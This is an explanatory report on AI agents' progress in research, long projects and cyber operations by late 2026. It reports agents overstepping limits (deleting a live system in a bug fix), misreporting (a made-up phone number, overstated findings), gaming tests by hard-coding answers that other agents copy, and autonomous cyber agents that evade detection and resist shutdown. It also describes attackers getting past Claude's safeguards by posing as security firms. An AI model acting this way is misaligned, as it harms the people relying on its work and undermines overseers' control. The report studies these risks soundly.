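OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish, without human help, the tasks that its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, so better models may account for only part of the rise.

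A success rate of 46% on these tasks implies a 50% time horizon of somewhat under three hours, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks. The two measures differ, because OpenAI doesn't count a task as a success if a human intervened even once. Even so, the gap supports Naam's argument that METR's chart overstates how well agents do on real work. If the failure rate per hour were constant, doubling the length of a task would cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%. The actual rate was 35%, which fits Zhao's explanation that a mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

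Success also depends on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring is probably easier because problems often show up in numbers the agent can watch, such as a sudden jump in the error rate. Serving code has to be correct, fast, and compatible with a large existing system.

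OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents despite these failures. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the average researcher's agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. The Rundown AI notes that running time measures activity, not the quality of the output.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether all this activity makes AI improve faster is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted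 free use of Anthropic's models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

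The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Naam also used. METR estimates that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

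METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

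Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it did this because the details could help other developers speed up. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the case. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

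The twofold figure deserves weight because METR saw far more than outsiders usually do. Anthropic stated in its amended securities filing of 10 November that it has met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. That statement does not confirm the figure, because Anthropic based it on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. Most of the tests behind METR's figure also have clear answers, and models do best on such tests, so the index could rise twice as fast while models' judgement about research barely improved.

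### The work that AI does not speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to eight, but the other 20 stay as they were, so the project takes 28 days. It goes about 3.6 times as fast, even though AI has sped up most of it tenfold. In general:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Here a is the share of the original work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. With a = 0.8 and s = 10, the formula gives 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can run on many processors at once.

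Even if AI finished its 80 days of work instantly, the project would go only five times as fast. Making AI ten times faster (s = 100) raises the speed-up from 3.6 to only 4.8, while extending its help from 80% to 90% of the work, with s still at 10, raises it from 3.6 to 5.3. The speed-up therefore depends more on how much of the work AI can do than on how fast AI does it. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

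In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to infer how much AI must be helping researchers. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. If growth in computing power has not sped up, the methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra arrives at roughly ten times as much labour, though she calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

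By the formula, a tenfold gain in labour requires AI to speed up more than 90% of what researchers do. Other evidence points to a much smaller gain. In METR's (2026) survey on AI use, participants typically reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If agents multiplied a team's work by ten, the team could lose 90% of its members and still get as much done. A willingness to lose 40% implies a multiplier of about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, it was asked at a different company, and colleagues have knowledge that agents lack, but these problems would have to be very large to explain the gap between 1.7 and ten.

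Extra computing power might close some of the gap. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. In his equation, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays fixed, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour, but doubling both labour and compute is enough. Allowing for growth in compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80%. METR's finding about training compute may not settle the matter, because Tadepalli's argument is about compute for experiments.

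The amount of code that researchers write does not show how much agents have sped up coding. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code output in 2026. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that two very different situations could explain the rise. Agents might have made coding at least 23 times as fast while extra code added little, so researchers moved on to other bottlenecks. Alternatively, coding might have sped up much less, but extra code was valuable enough for researchers to produce far more of it. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

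### Whether the bottlenecks will hold

Sceptics can point to limits that faster coding does not remove. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two: a fixed stock of processors can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new generation of models can take months. Events at OpenAI in August 2026 show how much demand there is for processors. The company restricted experiments with its Astra model for security reasons, and the processors assigned to such work fell by 59% within a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

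Judgement is another possible limit. If agents produce a thousand research proposals and can't tell which are good, people have to read them or computers have to test them. OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts are a small example of the checking that follows when output grows quickly. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies Amdahl's law to the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very fast progress, and its author expects AI to take substantially longer than the scenario predicts.

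The reply is that a, the share of the work that AI speeds up, keeps rising. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the measure, so the figures call for caution, but even a much smaller rise would matter. The formula limits the total speed-up only while there is some part of the work that AI can't speed up.

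Researchers can also reorganise their work around what AI has made easy. Agents that can set up 50 experiments can try them all and keep the best, so they need less judgement than a person who has time for only one. This uses more computing power, but Forethought argues that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same processors could test more ideas as research advances. It concludes that progress might keep accelerating despite both limits it examined.

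Lorica reports that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI research could soon run itself, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He points out that informed forecasts have recently been too low. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

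Over the next year, agents speeding up research further looks more likely than agents doing it with no people involved. Agents are finishing more of the tasks they receive and have begun to contribute ideas, but research without people also requires good judgement, and TASTE gives no sign that judgement is improving as quickly. Much depends on how far agents can substitute extra experiments for judgement, which takes computing power. Agents inside an AI company can use its data centres. An agent with no company behind it might have equally good ideas, but it would have to find its own processors to test them.

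## Building software and carrying out whole projects

Turning an idea that works in an experiment into something people can use usually takes a whole project. Suppose a museum asks an agent for a phone app that guides visitors around its galleries. The museum specifies only that families should enjoy it, so the agent has to work out what that means or ask. The parts of the app also depend on one another, so if the museum closes a gallery halfway through the work, the map, the routes and the spoken directions all have to change. Some steps depend on outsiders, such as the photographer who owns the rights to the pictures and the company that decides whether its app store will carry the app. Finally, the museum has to accept the finished app, and it will refuse one that crashes when visitors arrive, even if everything else is good.

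Projects also involve systems that other people rely on. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. A coding agent assigned a routine bug fix chose to delete the live system and rebuild it. The same fix might have passed every test on a practice system, but here it took the service down for 13 hours.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that handles unclear requests by filling in routine gaps itself and asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. The model carries on with other parts of the work while it waits. Earlier models sometimes treated a new message from the user as a new goal and lost the original one. On OpenAI's internal tests of moving databases, a job much like the wholesaler's change of bookkeeping program, Astra scored 63.9%, against 42.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.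 OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and even so Astra fell well short of a full score.

### Work that a client would accept

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could deliver work to a professional standard. They collected 240 projects, mostly past jobs bought from experienced freelancers. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the necessary files and a human professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours.

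An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or about six projects. These were mostly cheap, together worth $1,720 of the roughly $144,000 total. Across all the agents, the evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. In one typical failure, a video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. In another, a house looked different from one picture to the next.

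The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best score by July 2026 was Fable 5's 15.8%. In November, a table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. It also listed 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the model that Fable 5.2 replaced.

Better harnesses account for some of the rise since 2025. In July the evaluators gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. They also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. But Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the same kind of harness, so much of the improvement must come from the models.

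Even at 41.3%, a client would reject the agent's work on nearly six projects out of ten. The July examples suggest how agents fail now that they usually deliver something complete. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring looked good at first glance, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. Someone would have to open the 3D file to catch this, whereas a client could spot an eight-second video immediately.

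AI systems are bad at this kind of inspection. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models' work. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every good project, about two-thirds of the projects it accepted must have been bad. An agent that relies on a similar check before delivery will deliver a lot of faulty work.

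The index also shows that agents' success rates did not fall on projects that took professionals longer, and if anything rose slightly. A trained musician can quickly transcribe a piece of music that an agent can't transcribe at all, while an agent might finish a day's worth of coding in minutes. For work this varied, the number of hours a person would need is a poor predictor of whether an agent can do it.

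Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on tests like this one would not mean AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require talking to the client, working in a team or doing anything physical, so an agent could score 100% without having to do any of these.

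### Getting an app through Apple's review

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, designed a test around the outside parties that the index leaves out. What they call an open-world evaluation gives an agent one long, messy task in the real world. People may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing, and they read the records of what it did instead of relying on a single score.

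In the first test of the CRUX project, an agent had to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The app was deliberately simple, because the test was meant to show how the agent would cope with security certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's questionnaires and days of waiting. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

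The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had reached a decision. Partway through, without prompting, it passed these checks to helper agents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

People had to intervene five times. Apple's rules or a crash in the harness caused four of the interventions. For example, Apple blocks software from operating its two-factor login. The agent caused the fifth intervention when it could not find login details it had received earlier. After asking for help, it found a stored key and carried on.

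The records also showed that the agent had entered a made-up phone number on Apple's form, which no one noticed during the run. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent a number instead of asking. Apple approved the app despite the false number, a sound switch that did nothing, and a badly formatted screenshot. Passing an outside review is therefore weak evidence that the work is good.

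The test shows that an agent can do this, but one success is too few to estimate how often it would. Apple raised no objections, so we also don't know how the agent would have handled a rejection. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, which would probably lose fewer passwords but would still need the same help from people. The people in this test spent about eight hours on preparation and supplied the computer, the email account and an Apple developer account in somebody's name, and one of them had to approve the public release. The agent did almost everything else.

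### How a team of agents shares a project

A single agent can do only one thing at a time. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a processor. The agents worked in parallel, so they could fix several faults at once and specialise in different jobs. The compiler cost about $20,000 to build and could compile Linux, the operating system on most servers. Kapoor and colleagues report that enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics thought the compiler was worse than what a competent compiler engineer would produce.

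Mathematics offers a clearer test of teamwork because there is no dispute about whether the finished product works. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of it in Lean, a proof checker that requires every step to be spelled out. They finished in 11 days, though mathematicians had expected the work to take years.

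Their first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The remedy was Prove2Me, a platform from a Columbia University group. Several of its builders work at DAPLab, which describes the platform's central idea as one tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026).

Suppose theorem A follows from B and C. One agent can prove that A follows from them while a second agent proves B and a third proves C. Each agent needs to read only the three statements, not the others' proofs. When Lean has accepted all three proofs, the platform marks A as proved. An agent whose context window has filled up can consult the tree to see what still needs to be proved, so the plan no longer depends on any agent's memory.

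Lean rejects faulty proofs, but an agent could still waste days trying to prove a false statement. In the project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it. These checks were useful but fallible. According to the paper's log, one agent admitted on the last morning that it had approved a false statement. Another agent had found the mistake by calculating a case that the first had only argued about.

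The platform checked each proof separately and assumed the statements beneath it were true, so in principle two statements could have been proved from each other. After the last proof was added, the team rechecked the whole tree to rule out such circular proofs and any hidden assumptions. The final version contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean.

This took about six billion tokens of output, a token being a word or part of one. Anthropic used an internal model that it considers roughly comparable to Fable 5.1. At Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million tokens, the output alone would have cost an outside customer about $300,000. The agents were also poor at predicting how long the work would take. They estimated that one step would take weeks, and it took two hours and 16 minutes.

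The people on the team wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. They occasionally set priorities, for instance by asking for one of the intermediate theorems soon. Their larger contributions were choosing the goal and, when the first way of organising the agents failed, replacing it with one that worked. The agents also had a published proof to follow and existing Lean libraries to build on.

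Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project in which people did more. The theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Over 24 days, Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

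Axiom began by giving the agents a blueprint of the proof. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 people, eight of them for mathematical work. They also found a flaw in a published argument for one of the main component theorems, so their proof uses a different argument there. The blueprint people gave the agents was wrong in places, as plans for real projects usually are, but the errors did not stop the project.

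Both successes depended heavily on Lean. Thirty thousand pieces by dozens of agents fit together because Lean could check each one exactly. The museum's app has no such checker, so a mismatch like the wholesaler's incompatible customer numbers could go unnoticed. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to coordinate more than a thousand helper agents. For most projects, the number of agents now matters less than whether anyone can judge the quality of their work.

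### How cheating could spread

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed earlier open-world tests and found that reward hacking is common when agents run with full autonomy. In a team of agents, one agent's trick could also spread to all the others.

Suppose one agent on the museum's app can't get the route planner to work, so it hard-codes answers for only the routes that the tests cover. The tests pass, and the agent records the planner as finished. A second agent with a similar problem finds the trick in the shared notes and copies it.

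An exact checker like Lean would reject false proofs, though the agents might waste time trying to fool it. If the checker is a fallible critic, some cheats will get through, and the other agents could copy them.

Having agents review one another's work carries the same risk, because reviewers that run on the same model and read the same notes may all accept the same shortcut. The Fermat log is some evidence to the contrary, because agents corrected each other and one warned the others against overstating the result before the final recheck. But the log covers a single project, and Claude chose most of the excerpts, so it is a poor guide to how often such checks fail.

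The obvious precaution is to limit what agents see of each other's work, but agents also read each other's notes to avoid repeating mistakes. A platform like Prove2Me partly avoids this tradeoff, because an agent can build on a colleague's statement without reading the proof.

### Hands, factories and power

Suppose the museum decides it wants a handheld audio guide instead of an app. An agent could design the case, lay out the circuit board, write the software and order the parts online. Then a factory has to mould the case, and someone has to assemble the first device and drop it on a stone floor to see what breaks. Each round takes days or weeks and uses up material, whereas an agent can rerun a failed program within seconds.

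AI systems are already strong at the design stage. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. But as the engagement ring example shows, a high score on a design test doesn't guarantee a design that a jeweller would make.

The evidence on robots is weaker. On RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test that Anthropic ran itself, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. But a simulation includes only the difficulties its programmers thought of, so it may leave out problems such as tangled cables and stripped screws. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that robots still struggle in unstructured settings. It names self-driving vehicles as the notable exception, since they are used at large scale and have promising early safety records. This may be partly because a car mostly has to avoid touching things,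 while a robot that repairs a cooling pump has to grip, twist and pull on parts it may never have seen.

The most important machines for an AI system are the ones it runs on. Only a few companies can make the most advanced processors, and their factories depend on highly specialised equipment, very pure materials and thousands of trained workers. Data centres need steady electricity and cooling, and staff to replace failed parts. Bollinger and colleagues add that the most capable models run through a small number of cloud providers.

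None of this stops an AI system from carrying out a digital project for weeks or months. It doesn't have to build a power station, because people already run power stations for their own reasons. But depending on people gives them some control over the system, since they can cut off its electricity or refuse to rent it processors. To end that dependence permanently, it would need robots that could maintain and eventually replace an entire industrial supply chain, and current evidence doesn't come close to showing that robots can do this.

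## Cyber operations

An AI system that cannot rent processors could try to break into somebody else's, and stolen accounts could also give it money and information. Hacking suits AI agents, as mathematics does, because much of the work can be checked exactly. At the end of 2026, the strongest models can break into a well-protected practice network without help. Nobody has publicly shown that these models can keep up a campaign for months against defenders who are trying to stop them.

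### Why a campaign is harder than a break-in

Suppose an intelligence service wants everything a drug company learns about a new vaccine over the next six months. One of its hackers finds a flaw in the company's website. That may have taken skill, but it is a single problem, and solving it gives the service access only to the website. The research files are on other machines with other protections.

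Intruders who want to reach a company's files have to learn which machines it runs and who may use them, a step called reconnaissance. They need an initial way in and usually several more after that. What they find inside rarely matches their plan, so they have to keep changing the plan. They then have to keep their access for months while the company replaces computers and installs updates, and while its security staff look for unusual activity.

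Intruders get much less feedback once they are trying to stay hidden. A failed login produces an error message at once, but an analyst who has noticed something strange and is quietly watching gives no sign. Small daily risks also add up. If defenders have a 5% chance each day of finding and removing an intruder, its chance of lasting 60 days is 0.95^60, or about 5%. If the daily risk is 1%, its chance of lasting that long is about 55%.

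How far an intruder gets can depend heavily on how defenders react. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency got into both of the organisations they tried. The water facility quickly isolated them and shut down their attempts to go further. The government organisation received security alerts but failed to act on them.

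### Defining a highly autonomous cyber agent

A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA, is an AI system that could run a whole cyber campaign by itself. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, written by Ee, Rosen and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, introduced the term in March 2026. In *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article based on that work, they say a HACCA must at least be able to run operations that now take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months, with a budget of at least a million dollars. Their example is the US Office of Personnel Management breach disclosed in 2015, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks copying the security clearance records of millions of people.

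Twenty hackers working for three months do 60 person-months of work. To match them, a HACCA would have to sustain each line of work for three months and keep them all consistent, but it would not need a 60-month time horizon, because the twenty people work in parallel. Dozens of agents did something similar with Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean checked every piece of that project exactly, and there is no equivalent check for whether defenders have noticed a cyber campaign.

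The definition also requires more than skill at attacking. Ee and colleagues describe how a HACCA could sustain itself by setting up its own infrastructure, evading detection and avoiding shutdown. A model that is excellent at breaking into networks but needs a person to restart it after every setback would not meet the definition.

These abilities could also make a HACCA hard for its own operators to stop, because a system built to survive inside a hostile network has much of what it would need to resist being switched off. The Just Security article therefore considers whether a HACCA could escape its operators' control and become an unintended threat actor in its own right. The article treats this as unlikely but potentially very damaging.

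They thought HACCAs might be technically feasible before the end of the decade. Progress has been quick since then. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Models released since then have exceeded that trend too.

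### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attack and defence. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range.

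AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range, called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI did not plant a way in. Each agent started with a connection to the network but no account on its systems. AISI gave it no guidance beyond its objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research section.

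On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the counts at 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

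| | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
| Security of the network | Weak | Hardened |
| Deliberately planted way in | Yes | No |
| Best model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Successful runs | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Active defenders | None | None |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models also formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. This work is close to the research described earlier, but in a setting where experiments take minutes and give clear answers.

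AISI listed many caveats. It had switched off the safeguards meant to make the models refuse such work, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get the models to do. The range's computers had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, investigated alerts and responded to them. One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was also small, with no real users, no legacy systems and none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on.

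AISI had also misconfigured a router in the range, which let the models reach protected inner systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The completed runs therefore don't measure how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. The mistake doesn't fully explain the successes, however, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and never succeeded.

A model with a true success rate as low as 78% on this network could plausibly succeed in 12 of 12 runs, and such a result is much weaker evidence about other networks. But AISI's set-up may also have held the models back. AISI says a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. Budgets matter a great deal here because AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimated a 4.7-month doubling time, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero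 Energy used 73.1 million.

AISI judged that the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models' cyber abilities. The result does not show that either model is a HACCA, because a 15-hour run does not test persistence over months, and the network was unmonitored, so the agent faced no penalty for being noisy. However, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of about $11 an hour, running one agent nonstop for three months would cost about $24,000, so the cost of running a model is unlikely to be the obstacle.

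Tests by another evaluator, the security company Irregular, suggest where the models are still weak. Models have to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, the top category. On a separate set of 22 narrower challenges, some of them in evasion, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once. Occasional success at evasion isn't enough for a long campaign, because being caught once can end it, and Zero Energy hardly tested evasion.

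### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

AI agents have already attacked real organisations under human direction. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

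Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, tested stolen logins and sorted the stolen data by its likely intelligence value. It kept track of each operation over several days, so people did not have to work out where it had stopped.

People still made the decisions that mattered most. They chose the targets and built the harness, and they got past Claude's training against harmful requests by pretending to work for security firms. They then approved the move from looking at a network to breaking in, approved the use of stolen logins to go further, and decided which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

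Claude also often overstated what it had found, and it sometimes claimed to have logins that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The models that solved Zero Energy more than a year later must have caught most of their own errors, because no one checked their work. Some errors are harder to catch on a real network. An agent can test a login in a second, but it has to use judgement to decide whether a stolen document matters to a foreign ministry.

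IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes the change as people moving from operating attacks to supervising them. If people supply only 10 to 20% of the effort, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. IAPS also notes that the attackers exploited existing gaps, such as unpatched systems, and that nobody outside knows what the campaign achieved. Anthropic could see only what passed through its own model, so its account may miss work that people did elsewhere.

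The campaign was far from an independent actor. It served a government and ran on the servers of a company that could cut it off. That company, Anthropic, banned the accounts as it found them over the following ten days.

Since then, the skill an operator needs has fallen. RAND had found that 2025 models gave people no statistically significant help with offensive cyber tasks, and that people with AI tools almost never succeeded at the harder ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers concluded that the agents available by April 2026 had made offensive cyber abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

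### Weaknesses in cryptography

A weakness in cryptography could expose everyone who relies on the same mathematics, whereas a break-in exposes one organisation. Cryptography keeps messages and payments secret. It also provides digital signatures, which let a computer confirm, for example, that a software update comes from the software's maker.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work. Going from 128 bits to 64 therefore makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. The model needed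 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography on which internet security depends. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies promptly told the US government. They have not named the algorithms or released their methods. According to The Record, Britain's NCSC confirmed that the discovery is new and valid.

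The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers use different mathematics, so the weaknesses do not affect them. The Financial Times reported that the weaknesses do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on. Both companies have still moved up their own switch to the newer standards by several years, to the first half of 2027, and the US government has urged others to hurry.

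Fortunately for defenders, the laboratories that first found these weaknesses reported them. But two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so a third group with a comparable model could plausibly do the same. American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, as the joint statement notes. Secrecy gives everyone else time to change systems, but the sooner another capable model arrives, the less time they have.

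### Whether AI favours attack or defence

For decades, writers have described cyber weapons as strategic, yet cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, RAND, 2026) gives three reasons. Attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do, must work through complicated secrecy rules, and cannot assemble enough experts. Sulmeyer argues that the shortage of experts has been the tightest constraint and that AI agents will ease it.

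Russia's war in Ukraine fits this argument. The Just Security article cites an analysis by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyber operations became much less sophisticated within weeks of the invasion, as the attackers used up the technical resources they had prepared. Agents would have let the attackers keep up sophisticated operations for longer. They would probably have helped less with predicting the effects of an attack, since a test network can't show how a country will cope when its railways stop.

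Labour matters so much because an attacker with more of it can try more networks. By the earlier arithmetic, an intruder that faces a 5% daily risk of removal has about a 5% chance of lasting 60 days in one network. If the same attacker tries 30 networks, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one lasts 60 days is about 76%. That would take 30 skilled teams of human hackers, or about $470,000 to run one agent per network at the hourly cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

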